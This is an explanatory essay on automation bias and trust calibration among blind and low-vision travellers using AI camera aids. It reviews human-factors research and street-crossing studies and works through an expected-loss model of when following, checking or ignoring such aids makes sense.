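# Automation bias and blind users of AI navigation aids: over-reliance and trust calibration

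## Automation bias, calibrated trust and AI guidance for blind travellers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's advice instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first studied it in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms. It now also concerns blind and low-vision people who travel with a phone or smart glasses running a vision-language model, which is a language model that takes images or video as input as well as text. These travellers range from people with no light perception to people with some usable sight. The model can find a door, read the number on a bus or describe a street aloud, but it is sometimes wrong, and a listener who cannot see the street often cannot tell from the answer alone.

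Suppose a blind woman at a kerb on a street with no traffic lights holds up her phone and asks whether it is clear to cross. A second or two later, a confident voice replies that the road is clear and she can go. At the same moment, she hears a low hum on her left, which could be a slow electric car or the ventilation of the shop behind her. If she dismisses the hum because the voice sounded sure, that is automation bias. Whether it is still sensible to cross is a separate question, which depends on how often the model has been right about roads compared with her own hearing.

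A blind traveller makes a commission error when she acts on wrong advice, such as by stepping into the road after the system has wrongly reported that no car is coming. An omission error is missing a hazard because the system did not report it. For example, she might ask what lies ahead on the pavement, hear about a café and a bench, relax her cane sweep, and trip over a hire scooter that the description left out.

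Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means watching a system too little because it has seemed reliable. It concerns attention before the decision more than the decision itself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appeared when several tasks competed for the operator's attention, as they do when a blind traveller walks with a cane while listening for traffic and keeping a straight line. The review found both problems in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. This suggests that a warning label may not be enough, although findings from operators at their instruments may not apply unchanged to pedestrians.

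None of these errors shows by itself that a person relied on the system too much. Over-reliance means following a system when another available method has a better expected result, and under-reliance means ignoring a system when following it has a better expected result. The definitions use expected results because a reasonable choice can still turn out badly. The available alternatives are the cane, the dog, the traveller's hearing or a sighted helper, so the system should be compared with these rather than with perfect sight.

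*From White Canes to Edge AI*, a survey of navigation aids (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026), describes a study in which five people used smart glasses to find and reach objects. In one trial, the Meta AI assistant on Ray-Ban Meta glasses sent a participant to search the wrong side of the room for about four minutes. This was a commission error, but whether it was also over-reliance depends on how long the same person would have taken, over many such searches, by feeling along the furniture. The study's averages (126 seconds with Meta's assistant and 53 with a detector running locally) do not settle this because both come from people using a device.

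### Where the ideas came from

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about operators in process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers may consider the operator unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. One of these is monitoring. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the operator cannot recompute the machine's decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She added that even a motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Manual skill also fades without use, so an operator who takes over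 in an emergency is out of practice when the plant is behaving strangely.

Some of this applies almost unchanged to street crossings. A traveller who relies on a phone to cross streets gets less practice at judging traffic by ear, and will need that skill when the battery dies. Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but a vision-language model generally does not, because its wrong descriptions of a road sound just like its right ones. The point about boredom applies less well, because Bainbridge's operator sat watching a panel, whereas a blind pedestrian is still walking with a cane or dog and receiving information at every step.

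Bainbridge also described the opposite failure. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the two failures their usual names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions, while disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. They also identified abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without considering how this affects the people working with it.

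They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set an alarm without considering how rare the hazard is. Suppose an obstacle warning never misses an obstacle but also sounds on 5% of clear stretches of pavement. If only one stretch in a hundred has an obstacle, about five of every six warnings will be false, and a sensible person may switch the warning off.

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treated misuse and disuse as bad choices between automation and a manual alternative. People may not realise they have both options, or they may misjudge how useful each is. The idea of judging over-reliance against what else the traveller could have done comes from this view.

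Researchers used trust to explain why people rely on automation or reject it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) opens with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours and run aground after the navigation system malfunctioned, and with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, and it does not always follow trust. A traveller may trust an app but leave it in a pocket because both hands are full, or distrust it but follow it because there is nobody on the street to ask.

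A questionnaire that asks blind users how much they trust AI is weak evidence about whether they over-rely on it, because people who are generally readier to trust machines do not necessarily miss more of their failures. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the system's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4% of the automation's failures and low scorers caught 18.7%.

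### Two kinds of calibration

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system on a given task matches its reliability on that task. Lee and See called trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also described how finely trust tracks capability, using two terms that are useful for camera aids. With high functional specificity, a person trusts different functions to different degrees, so a traveller might trust a phone's reading of a printed menu but doubt its information about moving traffic. With high temporal specificity, trust rises and falls as conditions change. This is hard without sight, because a person with no light perception may not know that the lens is smeared or the street lamp is out.

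Model calibration is a property of the software alone: the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Among all the answers given with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* should be correct:

P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

A model can be well calibrated when a traveller's trust in it is not, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model reads bus numbers, reports 60% confidence, and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated on that task, but a traveller who boards every bus it names without asking the driver trusts it too much. The app's design may be the cause if it reads out the number without the percentage.

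Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in every shop sign it reads but is right about 70% of the time. A regular user who has learned that roughly three readings in ten are wrong, and who treats each one as probably right but confirms it at the door, has well-calibrated trust even though the model is badly calibrated. But the user can't tell which readings are wrong, and correcting the model's confidence to 70% for every sign would not help with that. The confidence score can help the user decide when to check only if it is lower for wrong readings than for right ones.

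### From camera frame to spoken answer

The app's answer depends on what the camera captures. In the simplest apps, the user takes one photograph. In a live mode, the app sends frames sampled from video, so the model receives no image of what happens between them. In both cases, anything outside the frame is missing, and a user who cannot see the screen may aim the camera badly.

Software then cuts each frame into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the words of the question. The model generates its reply one fragment at a time, and each fragment is a probable continuation given the image and the text so far. This procedure does not measure the distance to a car, and it does not automatically stop when the image is too dark or blurred to support an answer. Developers can train a model to decline in such cases, which researchers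 call abstention, but without this training a poor frame can produce a fluent guess. Finally, a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud.

AI guidance takes time to reach the traveller, so "The road is clear" describes the road as it was when the camera took the frame. Zandi and colleagues cite a prototype that sent images to a remote server just to label objects. The round trip took 570 to 650 milliseconds, during which a walking person covers about half a metre. Speech adds to the delay. A ten-word sentence lasts around three seconds at an ordinary speaking rate, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers some 40 metres in that time. Running the model on the phone removes the network delay and keeps the aid working where there is no signal, but faster answers are not necessarily more accurate. Envision (2026), which makes apps for blind users, announced work of this kind in April with the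 chip designer Arm and Google's Gemma 4 model.

Live assistants also mostly respond only when asked a question. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) reports on eight blind or visually impaired people who tried ChatGPT's voice mode with video. It worked well for static scenes but did not provide the continuous description they needed for moving ones. A user who assumes that silence after an answer means nothing has changed may make omission errors.

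### The products of 2026

Be My Eyes, the largest service by its own count, connects blind callers by video to sighted volunteers and also offers an AI describer, Be My AI. Its chief executive reported more than one million blind and low-vision users and ten million volunteers, according to Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation*. Microsoft's *Seeing AI* is a free app that reads text, describes photographs and identifies products, and Google's Lookout does similar work. Seven of the eleven blind participants in *StreetReaderAI* (2025), a study of an AI-narrated street map, already knew such tools at least moderately well. They knew Seeing AI, ChatGPT and Be My AI best.

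Live description is newer. On 1 October 2026 Google launched Guided Vision, a mode of its Gemini Live assistant that describes the camera's view and gives spoken cues for aiming, such as to pan right or step back. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) says its uses include reading tiny labels, matching clothes by colour and finding a dropped earbud. *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (InternetUA, 2026) relays a comparison with VoiceOver Live Recognition, Apple's iPhone equivalent. ScribeMe, an app by a blind 20-year-old Egyptian developer, gives a running commentary through phones or Meta glasses. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) reports that it has thousands of users in 140 countries, including the developer's sister, who used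 it to follow a safari in Kenya.

The length of an aid's spoken responses matters to someone who is also listening to the street. UploadVR notes that Meta tuned the assistant on its glasses to be brief so that it would not occupy the wearer's hearing for long, and later added an option for detailed responses. By contrast, Mirchandani (2026), in *AI can describe a picture*, reports a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave lengthy answers instead of the particular detail the user wanted. Some people, including the user pictured in Guide Dogs' *Google Gemini features for users with a vision impairment*, listen through bone-conducting headphones, which leave the ears open.

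Most of the uses that companies advertise involve nearby, stationary objects, and Google tells people not to navigate with Guided Vision. But the camera and microphone work just as well at a kerb, and nothing about the tool makes asking about traffic feel different from asking about a jar.

### How blind people travel without it

The word "navigation" covers at least three different tasks in travel without sight. Obstacle avoidance is getting through the next few steps without hitting or falling off anything. Wayfinding is knowing where one is and which way to go next. Scene description is learning what is nearby, whether or not it affects the route.

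The long white cane immediately detects obstacles, changes of surface and drops such as kerbs and stairs by touch. It covers only the ground, so it misses signs, branches and other things at head height. It has been hard to build electronic aids that do the same work. Zandi and colleagues describe a wearable combining sonar and a camera that detected 98% of obstacles in front of its ten testers but only 67% of drop-offs. Five of the testers were blindfolded sighted people.

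A guide dog leads its handler around obstacles and stops at crossings, but the handler still has to know the route and decide when to cross. Guide dogs are scarce, and one large school puts the cost of breeding, raising and training each one at about US$60,000, which the school pays. Zandi and colleagues also discuss a video study by Due of blind people walking with a guide dog or a remotely operated robot dog. It found that traveller and guide navigated together and that the traveller did not simply delegate the task. Many blind people are therefore already used to relying on a partner whose judgement they cannot fully inspect.

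Blind travellers use hearing to detect things beyond the cane's reach, including things behind them that a forward-facing camera would miss. Echoes reveal walls and openings. Travellers can keep a straight line by listening to the traffic running parallel to them, and when they hear that traffic start moving at a junction with lights, they can infer that the cars across their path have probably stopped. At a crossing without lights, they listen for a quiet gap, which works less well in wind, near roadworks and with slow electric cars. Professional instructors teach these methods in orientation and mobility training, which covers travelling safely with a cane or guide dog and by hearing and touch.

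Neither a cane nor a guide dog can read a sign, pick out the right entrance or plan a way round a closed street. Satellite navigation apps such as BlindSquare help with the route and announce nearby places, but they don't detect obstacles. For the rest, people have relied on memorised routes and asking others. Camera-based models help most with these remaining tasks, which is why people want them. The question at the kerb is awkward because it is phrased as a request for a scene description, but the person asking will use the answer to avoid moving obstacles.

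### Checking without sight

Travellers who can't check a system's claim by sight can still use a non-visual check, which tests the claim by touch, hearing, smell, memory, a second device or another person. If the phone reports a door two steps ahead, a hand or cane will soon confirm it. The smell of bread can confirm a bakery. Someone who has walked a route for years will know if the phone wrongly reports a bank on the corner. A second app can help, though less so if both apps work from the same blurred picture. Travellers can also ask a passer-by or call someone. Be My Eyes (2026) announced in March that wearers of Meta's glasses could start a hands-free video call to friends or family by voice.

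These checks differ in what they can verify. Touch can settle a question about a door but not about the expiry date on a tin, which needs another reader. Listening at the kerb gives strong evidence about whether a lorry is coming but poor evidence about a bicycle. Every check also takes time or effort or exposes the traveller to danger, so it is not always worth making.

People with low vision may also have a partial visual check. They may make out headlamps at dusk, a painted stripe on a kerb edge, or the shape of a bus but not its number. They outnumber blind people, with Zandi and colleagues citing World Health Organization figures of about 43 million blind people and 295 million with moderate to severe visual impairment. Partial sight can mislead, for instance in glare, and may leave a person overconfident in what they see. But it can expose some guidance errors that a person with no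 light perception would have to catch another way, so a study that averages results across both groups may understate how often people with no light perception miss these errors.

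## When following advice one cannot check is a mistake

A traveller who gets an answer from her phone can act on it, check it first, or rely instead on her own methods, such as using a cane or listening. The best choice depends on how often the phone's answers are right, how much harm a wrong one would do, and how much time, effort and risk the alternatives involve. Even rough estimates of these are enough to distinguish over-reliance from sensible use.

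### Three options and what each costs

Let *p* be the probability that the advice is right, and *L* the loss from acting on it when it is wrong. Someone who follows the advice without checking loses, on average:

(1 − *p*)*L*

Now suppose she checks first. The check has a cost *c* in time, effort or exposure to traffic, and she pays it whether or not the advice was right. It catches a share *d* of the errors and lets the rest through, so her average loss is:

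(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* + *c*

Checking is therefore better than following when the harm it prevents is greater than its cost:

*d*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

Her own method has an error rate *q* and a cost *m* of its own, and its average loss is *qL* + *m*.

The numbers in this example are invented. The phone is right 98% of the time. Stepping out in front of a car counts as a loss of 1,000, and walking up to the wrong shop door counts as a loss of 5. The weak non-visual check might be listening for a few seconds beside a noisy road, or quickly feeling the shopfront.

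| Option | Crossing a road (*L* = 1,000) | Finding a shop door (*L* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the phone | 20 | 0.1 |
| Glance first, if sighted (*d* = 0.95, *c* = 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.105 |
| Weak non-visual check (*d* = 0.5, *c* = 2) | 12 | 2.05 |
| Own method (*q* = 0.005, *m* = 3) | 8 | about 3 |

At the crossing, a sighted pedestrian can cut the expected loss from 20 to 1.1 with a quick glance. A blind pedestrian's best option is to wait for a gap and cross by traffic sound, which has an expected loss of 8. If she follows the phone instead, she is over-relying on it. At the shop door, following the phone has an expected loss of 0.1, compared with about 3 for feeling along the wall to find the door. Always following the phone is therefore a serious mistake at the crossing but sensible at the shop door.

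With these numbers, following the phone is the best option when *L* is below 200, and her own method is best above that. The weak check is never the best option, but it would become so at the crossing if it caught more than 70% of the phone's errors for the same effort. Following the phone would be better than crossing by ear if the phone were right more than 99.2% of the time.

The example also shows why a sighted tester's experience is a poor guide to a blind pedestrian's. A sighted pedestrian who glances first loses only 5.1 on average with a phone that is wrong one time in ten. A blind pedestrian loses more than that with any of her three options, even when her phone is wrong only one time in fifty.

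At a kerb, *p* should be the chance that the road is clear when the phone reports it clear. If the phone wrongly reports a car, the traveller only waits a few seconds, but if it wrongly reports a clear road, she may be hit. Overall accuracy can hide these dangerous errors. On a road that is clear 98% of the time, software that always answered "clear" would be right 98% of the time without using the camera.

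### Accepting a wrong answer is not enough to show bias

Suppose researchers follow this traveller around the shops for a month and find that she accepted every wrong answer the phone gave about doors. Automation bias could produce the same record, but a count of accepted errors cannot show that she over-relied on the phone, because she chose the least burdensome policy available and that policy includes accepting an occasional wrong answer. Experiments that vary how much effort checking takes come closer to showing over-reliance.

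Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the same distinction in the research on AI advice. Under an "outcome-graded" standard, reliance is appropriate only when the person accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. They object that nobody can apply this standard until the result is known, and that identical decisions can be graded differently. If two loan applicants submit exactly the same details and only one repays, the same advice was right to follow for one loan but not for the other. They prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, under which a person should accept advice when the AI is expected to do better than she would. Over-reliance is strategy-graded when it is defined by expected results. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, she should follow it when unsure, and doing so is not a mistake even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

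Still, automation bias includes ignoring evidence that contradicts the advice, and such evidence changes *p*. Suppose the woman at the kerb hears a low hum after her phone has reported a clear road. Before the hum, the odds that the phone was right were 49 to 1. If a hum like that is four times as likely when a car is coming as when none is, the odds fall to 49 to 4, and the chance that the phone is wrong rises from 2% to about 7.5%. The expected loss from following the phone rises from 20 to about 75. A traveller who gives the hum no weight is biased even if no car comes, because she still treats the expected loss as 20.

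A blind pedestrian can also treat different answers differently. Fok and Weld describe a policy of accepting an AI's positive recommendations, where it seldom errs, and checking only its negative ones. At a kerb, it makes more sense to choose which answers to check by the stakes. She can accept "a car is coming" at once, because an error means only a short wait, and check "clear" more carefully. Someone who counted how often she accepted the phone's advice, without separating the two answers, would not see how sensible this is.

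### Whether a fluent voice defeats the calculation

A critic can reply that travellers do not work out *p* from a record of successes and failures. On this view, the phone's complete, assured sentences raise trust beyond what any such calculation supports. If the voice leads a traveller to believe that *p* is 0.999, she will put the expected loss from following the advice at 1 and step out, although it is actually 20. Weighing the options carefully will not help her, because she started with the wrong value of *p*.

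The closest evidence concerns explanations. Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which adding an explanation made people trust an AI's recommendation more, and in one of them the quality of the explanation made no difference. They also cite findings that explanations made people more confident in their decisions, and note that this need not make the decisions better. If an empty explanation can increase trust, a fluent voice plausibly can too, but explanations and fluency are different things. A direct test would give people the same answers in a fluent and a halting voice and keep the error rate constant.

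Even if the critic is right, the standard for over-reliance still holds, because it depends on the phone's actual reliability and not on the traveller's opinion of it. The critic is predicting where people will fall short of the standard, and that prediction matters most when the stakes are high. At the shop door, trusting the phone too much does little damage, because following it would remain the best option until it was wrong about six times in ten.

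### Attention as an explanation of missed errors

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, presents a model of how attention lapses. In their model, features of the person, the situation and the automation together determine how much attention someone shifts from the automated task to other work. Since the automation usually functions well, nothing bad happens, and this encourages the person to shift still more. When the automation finally fails, the person may not have looked at the contrary evidence, or may have looked at it without taking it in.

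This suits an operator at a control panel, where the contrary evidence is on another dial and looking at it takes little effort. In the terms of the calculation, *d* is high, *c* is low, and what is missing is mostly attention. A blind traveller at a noisy kerb may give the traffic her full attention and still not hear a slow electric car. If the phone then wrongly reports a clear road and she believes it, more attention would not have revealed the error. An observer who sees only that she accepted the error cannot tell whether she was unable to hear the car or stopped listening once the phone had spoken.

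Other parts of the account do apply to blind users, and some may apply more strongly. A sighted person can watch the road while listening to the phone, but a blind person has to listen to both the phone and the traffic, so spoken advice about the road interferes with her best way of checking it. She is also less likely to learn of some errors. If the phone is wrong about a door, she soon feels a wall, but if it is wrong about a car whose driver quietly brakes, she may never find out. If the phone does well with doors and labels, she could then come to trust it more at the kerb, where she rarely discovers its errors. This is an inference from the model and was not tested in the original work.

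### Explanations that a traveller can verify

Fok and Weld argue that an AI's reasons for an answer improve a person's decision only to the extent that they make the answer easier to verify, and that most do not. In their main example, an AI reports that a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. A person given only this report must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it quickly and will notice if it goes through a wall.

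They contrast this with an AI that wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it most. The highlighted phrases praise the special effects and the theme. They are genuine and look convincing, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The explanation shows how the AI reached its answer, but a reader who relies on it will be more confident in the wrong label.

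Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In three they did better, but recommendations with confidence scores and no explanation produced the same benefit. In the remaining five, the person and the AI together also did better than either alone, and Fok and Weld judged that the explanations in these tests allowed people to verify the answer. However, five is a small number, and Fok and Weld made that judgement after the results were published.

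For a user who cannot see, the argument rules out even more explanations. The path drawn in the maze helps because the person using it can see it. If a phone reports that the road is clear and adds that both lanes are empty and no headlamps are visible, the added claims come from the same camera, and a blind user can verify none of them. She also spends several seconds listening to the phone instead of the traffic. She can, however, check "the door is two steps ahead, with a vertical metal handle on the left" by touch and "the cars beside you have just started moving" by ear. Both sentences raise *d* or lower *c*, the only effects an explanation can have in the calculation.

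Some answers cannot be checked this way. Fok and Weld point out that a valid path through the maze proves that it has a solution, but an invalid path does not prove that it has none. "The road is clear" is likewise a claim that something is absent. A description of the camera image cannot establish this, because a car may be outside the frame or may have come round the corner since the image was taken. Claims about doors, poles and handles are easier to support because the user can touch these objects.

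Catching an error also helps less when someone has no good alternative. Fok and Weld imagine two people who are 80% and 50% accurate on their own. Both use an AI that is right only 10% of the time and can tell perfectly when it is wrong. With its help, the first reaches 82% accuracy and the second 55%. The formula for checking leaves this difference out because it assumes that an error does no further harm once it is caught. At a kerb, a traveller who realises that the phone is wrong still has to get across, so the outcome depends on how well she can judge the traffic without it.

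### How safely blind pedestrians cross without AI

Traffic signals and stop signs create predictable breaks in traffic that a pedestrian can identify by ear. One blind participant in *The Modified Imitation Game*, a study of how people describe tasks such as crossing a street, said it was time to slow down if the parallel traffic had already started moving, because too little crossing time would remain. The U.S. Access Board's *Pedestrian Access to Modern Roundabouts* explains that roundabouts usually lack such breaks, so pedestrians must judge the speed and path of each approaching vehicle. Much of the research on unaided crossing has therefore taken place at roundabouts, where crossing by ear is hardest.

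In *Blind and Sighted Pedestrians' Judgments of Gaps in Traffic at Roundabouts*, Guth, Ashmead and colleagues (2005) asked six totally blind and six sighted adults to judge when they could reach the splitter island, which separates traffic entering the roundabout from traffic leaving it, before the next vehicle arrived. The blind participants were nearly 2.5 times less likely to judge correctly. They also took longer to detect usable gaps and missed more of them. These differences were significant only at the two busier of the three roundabouts. The average gap between vehicles was 5 seconds at one of these, 7 at the other and 20 at the quiet one, according to *Non-visual gap detection at roundabouts by pedestrians who are blind*, a summary of the study.

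Ashmead, Guth and colleagues (2005), in *Street crossing by sighted and blind pedestrians at a modern roundabout*, had six blind and six sighted people cross a two-lane urban roundabout. The blind participants waited three times as long to cross, and about 6% of their attempts were dangerous enough to require intervention, compared with none for the sighted group. Drivers often gave way on the entry lanes, but blind participants rarely crossed in response, perhaps because a stopped car makes little noise.

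If 6% replaces the invented 0.5% in the example, crossing by ear has an expected loss of 63, and following a phone that is right 98% of the time has an expected loss of 20. At that roundabout the phone would be the better choice, and refusing it would be under-reliance. This is a reason not to treat all reliance at kerbs as a mistake, though not yet a reason to use a phone there. The 6% comes from six people and counts interventions, not collisions, and a phone that is right 98% of the time elsewhere may do worse with two lanes of curving traffic. Walking to a different crossing may be better than either option. *Blind and Sighted Pedestrians’ Road-Crossing Judgments at a Single-Lane Roundabout* (Guth, Long and colleagues, 2013) compared two distances from a roundabout. The review *Auditory distance perception in humans* reports that judgements were safer at the greater distance, where there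 was less noise.

Traffic gaps are easier to judge on ordinary roads. In *A Pilot Study of Pedestrians with Visual Impairments Detecting Traffic Gaps*, Wall Emerson, Naghshineh and colleagues (2011) asked people standing beside a one-way road with no signals to hold down a button whenever they would be willing to start crossing. Blind participants made a poor choice in 23.8% of decisions and sighted participants in 14.2%. Most of these errors were missed opportunities to cross. Blind participants accepted a gap that was too short in only 1% of decisions, compared with 0.2% for sighted participants.

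With an error rate of 1%, the figure for crossing by ear in the example would be 13, still better than following the phone. But that rate probably understates the danger. The road takes six seconds to cross, and the rate covers only gaps that were shorter than that from the start. In longer gaps, blind participants typically kept the button down until a car was four or five seconds away. Someone who stepped off at the last moment she thought safe would have needed the driver to slow down.

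The error rate also depends heavily on the site, in ways a trained traveller can learn. *Research -- What did we learn from sitting in lawnchairs?* describes a study in which Wall Emerson and Sauerburger asked 22 blind people with normal hearing to sit beside quiet two-lane streets and raise a hand when they heard a vehicle. On straight approaches, when it was quiet, they heard every vehicle at least seven seconds before it arrived, which was long enough to cross both lanes. At a sharp bend the average warning was 5.22 seconds, and more than half of the vehicles became audible too late. *What is "Quiet"?*, from the same course on street crossing, reports that background noise affected detection more than anything else the researchers measured. On a quiet, straight road, silence is strong evidence that nothing is coming, and a phone can add little. At the bend, silence is much weaker evidence,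 but the phone's camera may not have a view round the corner either.

Quiet vehicles make hearing less reliable. Below 20 miles an hour, participants in Wall Emerson and colleagues' study detected a Toyota Prius hybrid when it was about two seconds away on average. At a junction with lights, eight blind participants listened for the surge of parallel traffic that marks a green signal. They missed the surge altogether about half the time when it consisted only of Ford Escape hybrids. A pedestrian who misses the surge usually just has to wait for the next green signal, but a slow hybrid turning across their path is more dangerous. *Vehicle Motion Alarms* describes figures from 12 US states in which hybrids were twice as likely as petrol cars to hit pedestrians, and the excess was entirely at low speeds. The figures come from a small sample and cover all pedestrians, not only blind ones.

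Those cars had no artificial warning sound. In *Probability of Detection of Electric Vehicles with Added Warning Sounds*, Roan, Neurauter and colleagues (2020) drove an electric car past 16 people in sleep masks while loudspeakers on the car played sounds designed to meet the US rule. On average, the listeners heard the car from farther away than the rule's minimum distance. But on some passes at 10 kilometres an hour, they did not detect it at that distance. These misses matter more to a pedestrian than the average does, because they determine how often someone who hears nothing would be wrong to assume that no car is near.

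Error rates measured in the laboratory or at the roadside are hard to convert into injuries. Wall Emerson and colleagues note that accident reports rarely record whether the victim could see, and that nobody knows how many crossings blind people avoid because they seem too dangerous. They cite a survey in which 13 of 163 visually impaired respondents had been hit by a vehicle and 47 had had a cane run over. These figures show that the danger is real, but the risk per crossing can't be calculated without knowing how many crossings the respondents made.

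The baseline differs between people as well as places. *Are normally-sighted, visually impaired and blind pedestrians accurate and reliable* (2012) found that pedestrians with low vision judged gaps about as well as sighted ones when they could use their sight. Everyone overestimated the gaps when relying on hearing alone, and blind participants did worst. The partial visual check that low vision allows may therefore be accurate and take little effort.

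Severe loss of sight also makes crossing slower. In a virtual-reality study, *Time at the curb, not the rate of head scanning*, Erkat-Cohen, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) found that people with severe-to-profound impairment took 1.82 times as long as sighted people to step off the kerb. The extra time came mainly from a few very long waits rather than a similar delay at every crossing. The simulation had no traffic sound, and the study did not measure whether decisions were safe, so it provides evidence about the delay in unaided crossing but not the error rate.

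People who have lost hearing as well as sight are the least able to get around without an aid. In *Experiences of people with dual sensory loss in various areas of life*, one woman said that when people were working in a nearby garden she could not hear approaching cars at all. Participants used pedestrian crossings and traffic lights, or asked someone to walk with them. Their alternative to using the phone may be to walk with a companion or not make the trip, so advice that would not be worth following for a blind traveller with good hearing could be worth following for them.

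## Experiments on over-reliance with sighted users

Most laboratory research on automated aids has tested sighted students and pilots using screens. The experimenters decided in advance when the aid would be wrong, and usually left the correct information on the same screen, so participants could catch the error by looking. These experiments therefore measure how often people skip an easy check. Blind travellers may miss an error because they have no easy check to make, so the error rates from these experiments do not directly apply to them. The experiments are more useful for explaining why people stop checking and for comparing remedies.

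### Monitoring an aid that is usually right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. For some, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were doing much worse. They caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for people whose routine varied. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

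A phone's accuracy also varies during a walk, as the light changes or the camera tilts, but this may not keep a blind traveller alert. The participants could see on their instruments when the routine had missed something, whereas a traveller may never learn of some of her phone's errors.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 1999 paper, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an aid with people who had none. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong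 and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct, of the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row shows omission errors. Students with an aid missed events that they would almost certainly have noticed without one. Commission errors were even more common. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

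Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) took the gap between the two groups as a warning about cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid did better overall than those who had only the gauges and map. A student who followed the aid's advice on every event would have scored 88, so the average student with the aid got very little from the gauges and map.

Based on the averages in the table, students with the aid made about 5 errors on the 88 events it handled correctly and 6.4 on the 12 it got wrong. Students without the aid made about 16 errors on the same 88 events and 0.2 on the other 12. The aid therefore did more harm than good if an error on those 12 events was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an error on the other 88.

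The difference in consequences can be far larger on a street, but a blind traveller has an advantage over the students. The students could not tell in advance which of the aid's announcements to check, because its failures were scattered at random through the flights. The traveller knows whether she is asking about a door or about traffic, and can choose to use the phone only for the door.

The students followed the aid even though they did not think it was nearly perfect. It announced 94% of events, but on average they believed it announced about 81%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Blind users who tell an interviewer that their app is often wrong may still follow it when it is wrong.

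### Failing to look and refusing to believe

A student who obeys a wrong instruction from the computer may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the computer instead. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario that included both the computer's message and the gauge readings. They imagined flying an airliner whose computer reported a fire in the first engine while the gauges showed that the second was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

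On average, the students showed no preference for the computer. They usually chose the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable, they chose each about equally often. Some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the simulator came mainly from failing to look at the other instruments.

This is mildly encouraging for a traveller who hears a hum after her phone has reported a clear road. If people weigh contrary evidence sensibly once they notice it, she may too. The students, however, read exact reliability figures, had time to think, and faced no consequences for choosing wrongly. A traveller with orientation and mobility training may know roughly how far she can trust her hearing on a given street, but she is much less likely to know how often her phone is right about traffic.

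People's later accounts of what evidence they used are unreliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots in simulated flights were prone to remember cues that had not been there but that they would have expected. A blind person who followed a phone's guidance across a road might similarly remember that the road was quiet, even though she never listened for traffic. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording what participants do before stepping out, such as whether they stop and turn their heads.

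### After the aid has been wrong

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

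This complicates the common advice that app makers should tell users about a system's weaknesses. A warning that the camera works poorly in low light might lead a traveller to check more carefully at dusk, but it might also lead her to excuse errors that have nothing to do with the light. The result depends on whether she can tell when the warning applies, and a person with no light perception often cannot.

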